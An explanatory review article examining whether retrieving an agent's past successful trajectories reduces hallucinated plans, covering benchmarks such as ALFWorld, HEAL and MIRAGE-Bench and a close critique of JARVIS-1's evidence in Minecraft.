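# Does Retrieving Past Experience Reduce Hallucinated Plans in Language-Model Agents?

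## What a hallucinated plan is and how it is measured

A language-model agent uses a large language model to carry out tasks. A program gives the model a task, turns the text it writes into a command, runs the command and returns the result to the model. The cycle repeats until the task is complete or the program stops it. Such agents shop on websites, repair software and tidy simulated kitchens. The model itself, without the prompts and storage around it, is called the agent's backbone.

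Language-model agents often write plans that do not fit their environment. A plan may call for an appliance the room does not contain, or continue as if a failed step had succeeded. Researchers call such plans hallucinated, a term borrowed from work on chatbots, where it means fluent text with no basis in fact or in the source. One proposed remedy is to store the agent's successful attempts, retrieve those most similar to the new task, and put them in the prompt as examples. Papers on this method usually report that agents finish more tasks with it. That is a different result from hallucinating less, and whether the two can be distinguished depends on what researchers count.

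### An agent at work

Suppose an agent in a text-only simulated kitchen is given the instruction "put a clean mug in the cabinet". It first reads an observation of a sentence or two that lists the countertops, drawers, cabinets and sink. It writes "go to countertop 1", and the simulator returns a description of what is there. If there is no mug, the agent looks elsewhere. Once it finds one, it has to pick it up, carry it to the sink, clean it, go to a cabinet, open the cabinet if it is closed, and put the mug inside.

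Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) write this loop as a short chain of functions in their survey, *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*. The agent cannot see the whole kitchen, so it works from a belief state $b_t$, its running picture of the world at step $t$. It forms a plan from this belief state and the goal $g$, $p_t = \Phi(b_t, g)$, and chooses an action from the belief state and the plan, $a_t = E(b_t, p_t)$. It then observes the result and updates its memory and belief state. The true state of the kitchen affects the action only through $b_t$, so an agent with a false belief can reason well and still walk to a dishwasher that is not there.

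A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, made up of the instruction and then the actions and observations in order. A demonstration is a trajectory or other worked example included in the prompt for the model to follow. Many agents' prompts include the same one or two demonstrations for every task, if only to show the model what a command looks like.

Choosing the examples to suit the task is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, which means searching a store of text for relevant passages and adding them to the prompt before the model writes. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes retrieval-augmented generation as the usual way to run an agent's long-term memory. The system turns the query and every stored item into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their content, and retrieves the items whose vectors are most similar to the query's. An experience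 memory retrieves past trajectories, or plans and lessons drawn from them, in this way. Retrieval-augmented planning is planning with these retrieved entries in the prompt.

### Where researchers test agents

The mug task comes from ALFWorld, a household simulator used throughout this literature. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues built it by turning a visual robotics benchmark into a text game (*ALFWorld*, 2020). It has six types of task, and the mug task belongs to "Clean & Place". There are 3,553 training tasks, and 134 test tasks in rooms that do not occur in training. The opening observation names every piece of furniture the agent can walk to, but the objects it needs may be shut inside that furniture. When a command fails, the simulator prints only "Nothing happens", without giving a reason. The agent's prompt may list the permitted commands. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied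 Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) prints a prompt that lists ten, including "take [object] from [object]" and "clean [object] with [object]".

*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is larger and requires more precise actions. Its 30 tasks come from the elementary-school science curriculum and are set in ten connected locations, with simulated heat, electricity, chemistry and plant growth. In one task, the agent must test whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It has to find the fork, wire it into a circuit with a light bulb, and put the fork in a blue box if the bulb lights. There are 25 kinds of action and roughly 200,000 ways to combine them with objects at any step, few of them meaningful. Agents earn partial credit for subgoals on a scale from 0 to 1, so a ScienceWorld result may be an average score rather than the share of tasks completed.

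*WebShop* (2022) presents a simulated online store in which the agent reads a shopper's request and must buy a product that matches it. Minecraft, a commercial video game, is the most open-ended of the four environments. Players dig raw materials from a landscape of blocks and craft them into tools. Many tools require another tool first, so plans involve long chains of preconditions (conditions that must be true before an action can work). JARVIS-1, an agent involved in the claim that retrieved successes correct hallucinated plans, plays Minecraft.

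### Hallucinated, or just wrong?

A hallucinated plan is a plan or action that contradicts or invents something about the task, the history or the environment the agent was shown. This definition follows *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that sorts agent hallucinations by what the agent is unfaithful to. An agent is unfaithful to its instructions if it is asked to put away a mug and also puts away a plate because it guesses the user would like that. It is unfaithful to the interaction history if it tries to wash the mug, reads "Nothing happens" and proceeds as though the mug were clean. It is unfaithful to its observations if it tries to open "dishwasher 1" in a kitchen whose initial description lists no dishwasher.

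The word "shown" matters in a simulator like ALFWorld. The opening description lists all the furniture, so if a plan uses a dishwasher that isn't listed, the agent has made it up. The description also leaves out the mug that the agent is asked to find, so a plan to search for the mug is not a hallucination.

Zhang and colleagues also distinguish hallucinated actions from other wrong actions. An agent can fail because it does not know how an interface works, or because it planned badly. Their example of bad planning is a simulated person who tries to walk without first standing up. That plan lacks a step, but it contains nothing false about the world.

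Lin and colleagues use a much wider definition than Zhang and colleagues. They count a plan as a reasoning hallucination if it looks plausible but is logically flawed or unsupported. One subtype is the "planning generation hallucination", where the agent misreads or misapplies information while planning a particular sub-goal. For example, an agent looking for a picnic spot chooses a lawn because it is open all day, without any sign that picnics are allowed there. A related subtype covers faulty decomposition of the task, including missing steps, as when the agent has a budget for the picnic food but never adds up the cost. An agent that forgets to pick up the mug before washing it has therefore hallucinated under Lin and colleagues' definition, but has only made a mistake under Zhang and colleagues'.

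The narrower definition is better for judging a memory. A demonstration that spells out every step will help an agent that leaves steps out, and if omissions count as hallucinations, nearly any gain in competence counts as a reduction in hallucination.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, come close to doing this. They discard runs that ended without an answer, for instance at a turn limit, and label each remaining run hallucinated if its final answer differs from the correct one. The rule works well enough for their aim, which is to find the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. It is also easy to apply. Annotators initially agreed on 98.9 percent of these labels, compared with 77.9 percent for the responsible step. Using the rule to test memory would be circular, because the hallucination rate on the remaining runs is one minus the success rate.

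### Four ways to fail with a mug

Nearly all studies report success rate, the share of tasks completed. Some also report an invalid-action rate, the share of actions the environment cannot execute. Neither is a hallucination rate, and the mug task shows how much the three can differ.

An invalid action can come from a hallucination, a skipped step or a wording error. If the agent writes "open dishwasher 1" and there is no dishwasher, it has hallucinated an object. If it stands at the sink and writes "clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1" while the mug is still on the countertop, both objects exist, but the agent has skipped a step. This would be a hallucination if the agent had also written that it was holding the mug. If the simulator expects "put mug 1 on cabinet 1" and the agent writes "place mug 1 inside cabinet 1", a strict parser rejects the command. This is a wording error because the agent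 is right about the kitchen, and a stored run can cause it if its commands are out of date. Inventing an operation that no permitted command performs is more than a wording error, and Zhang and colleagues count fabricated commands as unfaithful to the instructions.

ALFWorld prints "Nothing happens" in all three cases, so an invalid-action rate lumps them together.

The fourth agent does nothing wrong. It searches the drawers sensibly but reaches the step limit before finding the mug. According to *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), the only uncertainty in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld is the location of the objects a task needs, so unlucky searches are a natural way to fail in both. A retrieved example that sends the agent to the most likely shelf first could raise the success rate a good deal, even though the agent was not hallucinating.

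| Failure on the mug task | Hallucination? | Invalid action? | Lowers the success rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a dishwasher that does not exist | Yes | Yes | Only if the agent never recovers |
| Washes the mug before picking it up | No, unless it claims to be holding the mug | Yes | Only if the agent never recovers |
| Words a sound command wrongly | No, unless it invents an operation | Yes | Only if the agent never recovers |
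| Searches sensibly and runs out of steps | No | No | Yes |

Conversely, an agent can hallucinate without taking any invalid actions. For example, it might write that a dirty mug is already clean and take it straight to the cabinet.

How much this matters depends on how common each failure is. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024) had 18 models write action sequences for household tasks in two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and sorted the errors by type. In BEHAVIOR, GPT-4o's error rate was 1 percent for invented objects or actions and 36 percent for missing steps. In VirtualHome, the rates were 2 and 15.1 percent. Claude 3 Opus showed the reverse order in VirtualHome, with 17 percent for inventions and 12.8 percent for missing steps. But for a model like GPT-4o, a memory could halve invalid actions and barely reduce hallucination, because so few of the errors were hallucinations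 in the first place.

### HEAL: asking for things that are not there

Those low figures come from tasks that match the scene. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) modifies the benchmark of Li and colleagues so that the task and the scene disagree. Each prompt contains a task description and a list of the objects in the scene, with their possible states. The model must translate the task into a formal goal, such as "the book is inside the carton". The model takes no actions, so it has no history to be unfaithful to, and the study measures only what it invents about the scene.

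They created the disagreement between task and scene in four ways. They added an object missing from the scene to the task description (place the books on the shelf, and mind the printer), deleted a necessary object from the scene, or renamed scene objects with synonyms, so that "bucket" became "pail". In the harshest version, they replaced the scene's objects with those of an unrelated scene, so that the model had to plan how to put soap in a washing machine when the scene contained only a table and a plate. They gave the resulting 2,574 prompts to 12 models.

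One of their two measures is the share of objects mentioned in an output that are hallucinated. The table gives this share, in percent, for five of the models in VirtualHome.

| Model | Original prompts | Distractor added | Object removed | Synonyms | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
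| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The other measure is the share of objects known to be absent that the output mentions. GPT-4o mentioned 61 percent of them in the unrelated-scene condition. Rates were mostly lower in BEHAVIOR, where the instructions are more literal.

Chakraborty and colleagues describe synonyms as the mildest of the four changes overall. That holds for most of the smaller models, but synonyms were the worst change for Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a wide margin. A model that writes "bucket" when the list has "pail" has identified the right object but used the wrong name. This is the same wording error the mug agent made, and here it counts as hallucination. So even a direct count can mix wording errors with misunderstandings of the scene, and it helps to know which of the two a memory is fixing.

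Chakraborty and colleagues tried to reduce these hallucinations in three of the smaller models by giving feedback on the first answer. A general warning that the answer did not match the scene helped a little, and naming the missing objects helped much more. With Llama 3 8B in the unrelated scene, mentions of absent objects fell from 66 percent to 59 percent after the general warning and to 25 percent after the specific one. The specific warning requires a checker that already knows which objects are missing, and even then the model still mentioned a quarter of them. The study did not test retrieved experience.

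A model that avoids hallucination does not necessarily plan correctly. When the necessary objects are missing, the right output is a refusal or an empty plan. Among the outputs with no hallucination in the unrelated-scene condition, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused or left the plan empty 74 percent of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 66 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B only 19 percent. When only some objects were removed, every model did so less than 21 percent of the time. Otherwise, the models substituted objects that were in the room. For example, a model asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom without one turned on the shower, and a model asked to pick up a cat that wasn't in the scene picked up some clothes. Every object in those plans exists, so a memory that taught an agent to use only listed objects could bring the hallucination rate to zero without changing this behavior.

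### MIRAGE-Bench: freezing the moment before the mistake

HEAL does not test agents inside the loop, where they build up a history that they can then contradict. Hallucination inside the loop is hard to study because runs diverge, and the same agent on the same task may never reach the tricky moment twice. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by taking snapshots. They ran agents in six existing environments, including web browsing, office work, software repair and customer service, and looked for moments that tend to provoke hallucination. They discarded runs that failed for other reasons, such as hitting the step limit. Then they saved the agent's full input just before the decision and asked each model for only the next action.

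In one snapshot, the agent has to tell two colleagues, Mike and Mark, that their passwords are invalid. It has written to Mike and clicked to open the chat with Mark, but the click failed and Mike's chat is still on the screen. A faithful agent notices this and tries again, while a hallucinating agent types Mark's message into Mike's chat, which is a valid action in the software.

Such cases need a judge that can read the context, so Zhang and colleagues used another language model, o4-mini, to grade each action as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. On a sample of 160 cases, its grades matched those of human annotators about 76 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to detect large differences, but an effect of a few percentage points would be hard to trust based on these grades alone.

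Among the models that completed the evaluation, overall hallucination rates ranged from 29 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, with the open model Qwen2.5 32B at 32 percent and GPT-4o at 34 percent. The kind of situation mattered more than the model. When the goal was impossible to reach, every one of these models hallucinated in at least 41 percent of cases, but most of them almost never hallucinated when the distraction was a pop-up. The snapshots were chosen because they were likely to mislead agents, so the rates do not measure how often agents hallucinate in ordinary work. These rates and HEAL's also come from models from 2024 and 2025, so they cannot be used to estimate the rates for current models.

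### What would show that retrieval helps

Retrieving past experience could reduce hallucinated plans or increase them. Lin and colleagues list stores of past experience among the remedies for agent hallucination, and irrelevant retrieved memories among its causes. Zhang and colleagues warn that adding outside knowledge can make an agent less faithful by encouraging it to rely on what it already has over what is in front of it. They did not test this. In the mug task, for example, the agent might retrieve an example where the mug is in cabinet 3 and plan to go there, even though the current kitchen has only two cabinets.

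To find out whether retrieval reduces hallucinated plans, researchers have to run the same agent with and without its memory and count the hallucinations directly. Both runs must use the same backbone, instructions, command list, tasks and step limit. If the no-memory baseline has no example at all, not even a fixed demonstration, an improvement may come from seeing any example rather than from retrieval.

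Hallucination counts also need a denominator, such as the number of tasks or actions. An agent that finishes in ten steps has fewer chances to hallucinate than one that takes forty, so a memory that only shortens runs will lower hallucinations per task but may not change hallucinations per action. An agent that stops trying will score well on both measures, so the success rate should be reported with them. Snapshots allow a cleaner comparison of single decisions, because researchers can hold the instruction, history and observation fixed and check whether the agent still hallucinates when the retrieved example is added or removed.

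## The claim that retrieved successes correct hallucinated plans

The idea that an agent's past successes can correct its hallucinated plans comes from research on Minecraft. In *JARVIS-1*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023) described an agent that plans using its own stored successes. They say the retrieved plans, which they call a "demonstration prompt", ground the language model's general knowledge in the game and "solve the hallucination within LLMs".

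Researchers credited ordinary retrieval with reducing hallucination before JARVIS-1 appeared. *ExpeL* (2023), published a few months earlier, mentions this benefit briefly as background to its work on agents that learn from experience. But a stored plan records steps that worked once, in one place, rather than general rules like those in a reference document, so the planner still has to work out which steps apply to the new task.

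Two later papers repeat the claim almost word for word, along with the formula behind it: *Hierarchical Auto-Organizing System for Open-Ended Multi-Agent Navigation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and *Do We Really Need a Complex Agent System?* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a system named STEVE-2. Both papers include ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. The navigation paper removes a shared map and the mechanism that sorts agents into groups. The STEVE-2 paper removes training from a larger teacher model and a module that supplies extra knowledge. Neither paper removes the memory, so they add no evidence for the claim.

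### What the planner gets wrong

Wang and colleagues do not define hallucination, but they worry about plans with wrong object names, wrong quantities and unmet preconditions. These errors are harder to classify in Minecraft than in ALFWorld, where the opening observation lists all the furniture. Minecraft agents get no comparable list, so the planner relies heavily on what its language model learned about the game in training. A plan is hallucinated if it calls for an item that the game does not have, whereas leaving out the crafting table is a skipped step.

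In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which items a player needs in order to obtain others. Its answers left out some requirements and included items that do not exist. When they told the model that an attempt had failed and asked it to correct itself, it often repeated the same errors.

### How JARVIS-1 makes a plan

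JARVIS-1 has a planner, a controller and a memory. The planner is a GPT model that writes a list of short goals. The controller, STEVE-1 (unrelated to STEVE-2), turns a goal such as "chop down trees" into key presses and mouse movements. The planner works only with text, so a third model, MineCLIP, compares the current image with about 1,000 sentences about Minecraft and passes the matching ones to the planner. The planner might receive a sentence saying that there are sheep in the acacia plains, followed by a description of the agent's location and inventory.

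Suppose the agent has an empty inventory and must craft an enchanting table, which players use to add magical properties to their tools. The recipe takes one book, two diamonds and four blocks of obsidian, a rock that requires a diamond pickaxe to mine. The task has more than 20 sub-goals.

JARVIS-1 first reasons backwards from the task by asking its language model what the task requires. The model returns sub-goals, such as obtaining a book, diamonds and obsidian. JARVIS-1 can repeat the question for each sub-goal, up to a fixed depth. It then combines each sub-goal that appears in the memory with the agent's current view of the world to form a query.

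JARVIS-1 first uses CLIP, a model that represents text and images as vectors, to compare the text of the query with the task name of every stored plan, and keeps the plans whose similarity exceeds a threshold. It then ranks those by how closely the scene stored with each plan resembles the current view, and takes the best match for each sub-goal. If the agent is standing in a forest, a plan for getting diamonds from another forest scene should rank above one from a desert scene.

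The retrieved plans go into the prompt with the task and the description of the situation. The prompt also has a fixed demonstration, a plan for a simple wooden tool. (The request in it is for a pickaxe and the plan makes an axe.)

Here the memory could correct a factual error. Without it, the planner might send the agent to mine obsidian with an iron pickaxe. A stored obsidian plan would include crafting a diamond pickaxe from three diamonds and two sticks. But the agent now needs five diamonds, three for the pickaxe and two for the table, and the planner has to add these up because the total may not appear in any retrieved plan.

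Before JARVIS-1 acts, its language model checks the plan by predicting the inventory after each step and looking for steps whose preconditions do not hold. In the sample prompt for this check, the model identifies that a plan to craft a wooden axe will fail because the agent has no crafting table. The controller then carries out the corrected plan. If a step fails, the language model uses the error and the current inventory to explain what went wrong and write a new plan.

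When the agent completes a task, JARVIS-1 stores the task, the goals it actually carried out and a record of its situation. According to the main text, this record describes the situation at the time of planning, but according to the appendix, it describes the state when the agent completes the task. The difference could affect the ranking, because an agent that has just found a diamond is deep underground, while an agent starting the next diamond task is usually on the surface.

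### The formula

Wang and colleagues express retrieval-augmented planning with a formula from earlier work on retrieval-augmented generation:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in Z_k} p_{\text{ret}}(z \mid x)\, p_{\text{plan}}(y \mid x, z)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the instruction, $y$ is a possible plan and $z$ is an entry in the memory. $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the system generates plan $y$ when given instruction $x$. $p_{\text{ret}}(z \mid x)$ is the weight that the retrieval model gives to entry $z$, and $p_{\text{plan}}(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that the planner generates $y$ when given both the instruction and that entry. The formula is an approximation because the sum covers only $Z_k$, the $k$ entries that the retrieval model ranks highest.

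Suppose the memory returns two obsidian plans with weights 0.7 and 0.3. The planner chooses the right pickaxe 90 percent of the time after reading the first plan and 40 percent after reading the second. Overall, it chooses the right pickaxe with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75 percent.

The retrieval weight comes from the images:

$$p_{\text{ret}}(z \mid x) \propto \text{CLIP}_v(s_z)^\top \text{CLIP}_v(s_x)$$

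Here $s_z$ is the scene stored with the entry, $s_x$ is the current scene, and $\text{CLIP}_v$ turns each into a vector. The product is larger when the scenes look more alike. In practice, JARVIS-1 uses this product only to rank the entries. It also puts the chosen plans into the prompt as references, whereas under the formula, the planner would consider each entry separately and average the results.

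No term in the formula depends on the rules of Minecraft or the true state of the world. Whether a retrieved plan makes a hallucination less likely depends on how the planner responds to it, which has to be tested experimentally.

### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues say they tested JARVIS-1 on more than 200 tasks, but the 11 groups they list add up to 190. They report at least 30 runs per task, but the appendix shows slightly fewer for four tasks and several hundred for the most important ones.

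The main comparison is with DEPS, the same team's earlier agent, which has no memory of past tasks. DEPS describes each failure, explains it and writes a new plan (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023, *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*). The table gives average success rates from the JARVIS-1 paper, in percent, for seven of the groups.

| Task group | Example | DEPS | JARVIS-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | Wooden pickaxe | 80.23 | 88.84 |
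| Stone | Furnace | 69.27 | 88.69 |
| Iron | Iron door | 16.92 | 34.63 |
| Gold | Golden axe | 2.20 | 6.85 |
| Diamond | Diamond pickaxe | 2.42 | 8.99 |
| Blocks | Granite | 58.02 | 80.34 |
| Food | Cooked mutton | 22.85 | 46.75 |

JARVIS-1 did better in every group. It also needed less re-planning, usually reaching an executable plan after two or three rounds, compared with more than six for DEPS.

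The team then varied the memory. JARVIS-1 built it up over four rounds of practice on the task set and ended with 425 successful trajectories. As the memory grew, success rates rose for all the key items the team tracked. They also compared three ways of searching the memory. Matching only the text of the instruction worked worst, first reasoning backwards to sub-goals worked better, and adding the agent's view and other details of its situation worked best.

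The hardest task was obtaining a diamond pickaxe. JARVIS-1 succeeded in 6.2 percent of runs within 20 minutes of game time and 12.5 percent within 60, although the appendix lists the 6.2 percent rate for 36,000 steps, which is 30 minutes at the game's speed. That rate is fairly precise because it comes from 692 runs, about 43 of them successful. VPT, an agent that its developers had fine-tuned for this task, improved from 2.5 to 3 percent with the same extra time.

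The share of runs that have succeeded by a given minute can only go up, so the rise during these longer runs doesn't by itself support Wang and colleagues' interpretation that JARVIS-1 keeps improving its skills. They also report that JARVIS-1 makes a new pickaxe when the old one breaks, while VPT uses the wrong tools or crafts unnecessary items. That is good evidence of re-planning but weak evidence about memory, because every version of JARVIS-1 in this test had a memory.

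### Does higher success mean fewer hallucinations?

The main text reports success rates and rounds of re-planning, and the appendix adds success rates for individual tasks. Neither counts invented items or false recipes, so none of these figures is a hallucination rate. The argument that memory reduces hallucination therefore relies on task success, and other differences between the agents could explain much of the gain.

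JARVIS-1 checks its own plans before it acts, which DEPS does not do. JARVIS-1 also practiced on the full set of tasks before the test, so its memory may well have contained a successful plan for the task it faced, while DEPS had no such practice. The two agents get their descriptions of the world differently, and DEPS has a trained component that picks the nearest of several possible goals. The JARVIS-1 paper states that all the agents used OpenAI's models, but it does not specify which controller DEPS had in this comparison.

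Wang and colleagues credit another part of JARVIS-1 with reducing hallucination. They write that describing the scene with sentences matched by MineCLIP leads to plans with "much less hallucination" than having a single model handle both images and planning, but they give no hallucination count for this claim either.

The controller is an even bigger problem for the argument. The JARVIS-1 paper identifies it as often the bottleneck in diamond tasks, because it cannot reliably carry out the planner's instructions. DEPS obtained a diamond in 0.6 percent of runs with its learned controller, but in 60 percent when Wang and colleagues gave it an oracle controller, which carries out goals without the learned controller's failures. It succeeded 50 percent of the time in MC-TextWorld, a text version of the game that keeps the crafting and mining rules and needs no controller.

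If about half of DEPS's attempts at a diamond already had a sound plan, perfect planning could at most double its success rate with the same controller and time limit. JARVIS-1's success rate on diamond tasks was 3.7 times that of DEPS. For sounder plans alone to explain the gap, DEPS's plans could have been sound no more than 27 percent of the time. This rough calculation cannot show whether better planning explains the gap, because the two papers used different time limits and versions of the game, and an agent that re-plans less has more time to dig. The JARVIS-1 paper reports only that DEPS produces accurate and executable diamond plans less than 50 percent of the time. It gives no matching figure for JARVIS-1, which would have been much more direct evidence for or against the claim.

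The gap on easy tasks suggests the same thing. In the Blocks group, the agent starts with an iron axe, and some tasks require only chopping down a tree. Those tasks leave little room for a hallucinated plan, yet JARVIS-1 leads by 22 points across the group. The group does include tasks that need several steps, such as mining gold ore.

Wang and colleagues also ran JARVIS-1 with different language models. ChatGPT did almost as well as GPT-4, which they take as a sign that memory strengthens planning. But DEPS, which has no memory, had already narrowed the gap between these models. On hunting and food tasks, GPT-4 succeeded 38 percent of the time and ChatGPT 3 percent when neither could revise its plan. With DEPS, the rates were 63 and 50 percent. Feedback and re-planning could also have narrowed the gap in JARVIS-1.

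The result for Llama 2 70B, an open model, is harder to reconcile with the claim. It performed poorly in JARVIS-1 even after four rounds of practice, especially on long tasks. A smaller Llama model did about as well as ChatGPT after training on Minecraft text. If retrieved successes could make up for missing or false knowledge, the 70B model, which lacked that training, should have had the most to gain. But a weak planner succeeds less often, so Llama 2 70B may have had few useful plans to retrieve.

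### The best case for the claim

There is good reason to expect successful plans to correct some hallucinations. JARVIS-1 stores the goals the agent actually carried out, and the agent cannot craft an item that does not exist in the game, so a stored success cannot depend on crafting an invented item.

Self-checking does not reliably correct hallucinated plans, because the same model writes the plan and checks it. If the model has wrongly learned that an iron pickaxe can mine obsidian, it may make that mistake in the plan and then approve it. A failure is also less informative than a success. Lee and colleagues point out that an agent that learns only that a step failed cannot tell whether it had the wrong requirements or chose the wrong action. The controller may also have made an error. They value successes for this reason. When their agent obtains an item, it replaces its assumed requirements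 for that item with a record of what it used up.

The drop from more than six rounds of re-planning to two or three fits this explanation. Better first plans need fewer corrections, and the number of rounds reflects plan quality more directly than the success rate does. But self-checking would also lower the number, because an error that JARVIS-1 catches before acting never causes a failure that leads to another round. Counting the rounds with self-checking on and the memory off would separate the two effects, but the paper does not report that count.

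The experiment on memory size is stronger evidence. It compares JARVIS-1 with itself as its memory grows, so the self-check, the error feedback and the controller cannot explain the rise in success. Success also varied with the search method used to retrieve plans, which should not happen if any extra example in the prompt were enough. Together, these experiments are reasonable evidence that relevant memories help the agent complete tasks.

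Retrieved successes could still help without correcting anything false, because a memory of successes favors plans that the controller is good at carrying out. In the DEPS experiments, the controller collected oak wood in 39 percent of attempts and birch in 29 percent. It mined one iron ore in 40 percent of attempts, but three in only 16 percent. JARVIS-1 uses a different controller, whose skills are also uneven. An agent that stores only its successes will tend to keep more oak plans than birch plans, and retrieving them will raise its success rate, even though the birch plans it never stored may have been just as accurate about the game.

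For JARVIS-1, a direct test would count the invented items and recipes in the planner's first draft, with and without retrieved plans, before any self-check or feedback. Running the test in MC-TextWorld would remove the controller from the comparison. Lee and colleagues already score an agent's knowledge similarly, by counting the items whose requirements the agent has exactly right. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), an audit of Minecraft agents that learn from experience, already keeps some of the necessary records. It includes a text-only memory modeled on JARVIS-1 that stores the proposed plan separately from the instructions the controller received, so a hallucination in the plan stays visible even if the agent later corrects it and completes the task.

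## How past experience is stored and found

JARVIS-1 stores the goals of a successful run but not the key presses. Other agents store more or less detail, and what they leave out limits which errors a retrieved memory can correct. For example, a stored plan that omits the mug's location cannot help an agent look for a mug.

### What agents keep from a run

*RAP* (Kagaya, Thong and colleagues, 2024) keeps the most complete record. For each successful attempt, its agent saves the task, the overall plan, and every thought, action and observation. An agent that retrieves such a trajectory can copy the wording of a command that worked and see how the simulator responded. But the trajectory also contains many details about a different room from the one the agent is now in.

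HELPER, a household robot in a simulated home, stores only users' requests and the programs that carried them out. Sarch, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Ended Instructable Embodied Agents with Memory-Augmented Large Language Models*, give the example of a user who asks for "the Mary cleaning" and explains that this means washing two plates and two cups. If the user confirms that the robot did this properly, HELPER saves the request with its Python program, and the next time the user only has to name the routine. For each new request, HELPER retrieves the three stored requests whose vectors are closest to that of the new one and puts them in the prompt with their programs.

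A program preserves the order of operations in a form the robot can run, but it leaves out the observations and anything that went wrong. In a test with 40 personal requests, 30 of which asked for changes to the stored routine, HELPER wrote a correct plan for 37. In one of the three errors, the user wanted two coffees instead of one, and the planner adapted the stored program by putting two mugs in the coffee maker at once. The stored program had worked with one mug and contained no information that two wouldn't fit.

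HELPER's prompt also lists every object name a program may use. But in one sample that Sarch and colleagues print, the planner puts tissue boxes on a "Table", when the only tables listed are a dining table, a coffee table and a side table. This is probably a wording error, since the user had said "table". None of the three retrieved programs put anything on a table, so none showed the correct name.

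On TEACh, a benchmark of household tasks given through dialogue, HELPER completed 13.73 percent of tasks in unfamiliar rooms with retrieved examples and 11.27 percent with a fixed set. Planning was not the main obstacle, since HELPER completed 30.23 percent when it had perfect perception, accurate failure reports and a higher limit on failed actions.

*ExpeL* keeps whole trajectories and also turns them into written lessons. During practice, the agent retries failed tasks up to three times, so its store often holds a failed and a successful attempt at the same task. GPT-4 compares the two and also looks for patterns across successes on different tasks. It can add, edit, upvote or downvote a lesson. A new lesson starts with a score of two, and the system deletes it if downvotes bring its score to zero. At test time, the prompt contains all the lessons and, in ALFWorld, the successful trajectories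 from the two most similar tasks.

Some of these lessons address hallucination directly. The first in the ALFWorld list is to confirm that an item is present before interacting with it. Another is that a pan is more likely to be on a stove burner or countertop than in a cabinet or drawer. The paper shows two attempts at a task with a pan. ReAct, an agent that alternates written thoughts with actions, has fixed demonstrations in its prompt but no memory of past tasks. It searched at length and then tried to take a pan from a countertop where it had seen only a mug. The ExpeL agent started at the stove and found the pan on the second burner. It may have avoided the hallucination simply because it found the pan early.

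Lessons can apply to rooms that no stored run covers, but they omit the exact commands, and they can be wrong. When the ExpeL team also drew lessons from the agent's explanations of its own failures, success on a question-answering test fell from 39 to 29 percent. The team suspects that some of the explanations were hallucinated. In ALFWorld, where exact commands matter more, trajectories helped more than lessons. ReAct completed 40 percent of the tasks. The ExpeL agent completed 50 percent with lessons alone, 55 percent with retrieved trajectories alone, and 59 percent with both.

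*Memp* (2025) found a similar trade-off between full trajectories and short scripts that summarize them. Trajectories suited tasks close to ones the agent had already completed, while scripts carried over better to different tasks, and agents did best when they had both.

A trajectory or script may not state an action's preconditions. A run in which the agent washes a mug at the sink shows that the command worked, but the reader has to infer that the agent must be holding the mug. *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that stores each procedure with a goal, a sequence of actions, and patterns that describe the situation before and after. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) proposes a graph of which action follows which, and in what state. Such records could correct a skipped step more directly than a trajectory or script. In the first system, however, a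 language model infers the preconditions from old observations, so the system would store a wrong inference as a rule.

### How RAP chooses a memory

RAP searches its memory during the task as well as at the start. One of the runs that Kagaya and colleagues print has the instruction "put a mug in desk", and it goes through these steps:

1. **Overall plan.** The language model reads the task and plans to find and take a mug, then put it in the desk.
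2. **Action plan.** It writes down what to do next, which is to find a mug.
3. **Retrieval key.** It shortens the action plan to a search phrase, "search mug".
4. **Search.** RAP scores the stored trajectories by their similarity to the task, the overall plan and the key.
5. **Window.** RAP cuts each retrieved trajectory down to the steps around the best match and puts those in the prompt. The rest of the trajectory could distract the model.
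6. **Next action.** The model writes "go to shelf 1", and the simulator replies that there is a mug on the shelf.

The agent takes the mug and writes a new action plan to put it on the desk. The key becomes "action put", and RAP searches again. The agent then goes to the desk and puts the mug down, finishing the task in four commands.

The score in step 4 is a weighted sum:

$$\text{Score}(S_0, L_i) = w_t\,\text{sim}(T_0, T_i) + w_p\,\text{sim}(p_0, p_i) + w_k\,\text{sim}(k_0, \tau_i)$$

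The agent's current situation $S_0$ consists of its task $T_0$, overall plan $p_0$ and retrieval key $k_0$. Each stored record $L_i$ has a task $T_i$, plan $p_i$ and trajectory $\tau_i$. The weights $w_t$, $w_p$ and $w_k$ set how much each part counts. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is higher when two vectors point in closer directions.

The key is a short phrase and the trajectory is long, so RAP compares the key with each step separately and uses the highest similarity. It compares a key like "search mug" with the stored observations, because those show where objects were, and a key like "action put" with the stored actions. For robots that work from camera images, the key is the current image, similar to how JARVIS-1 compares scenes.

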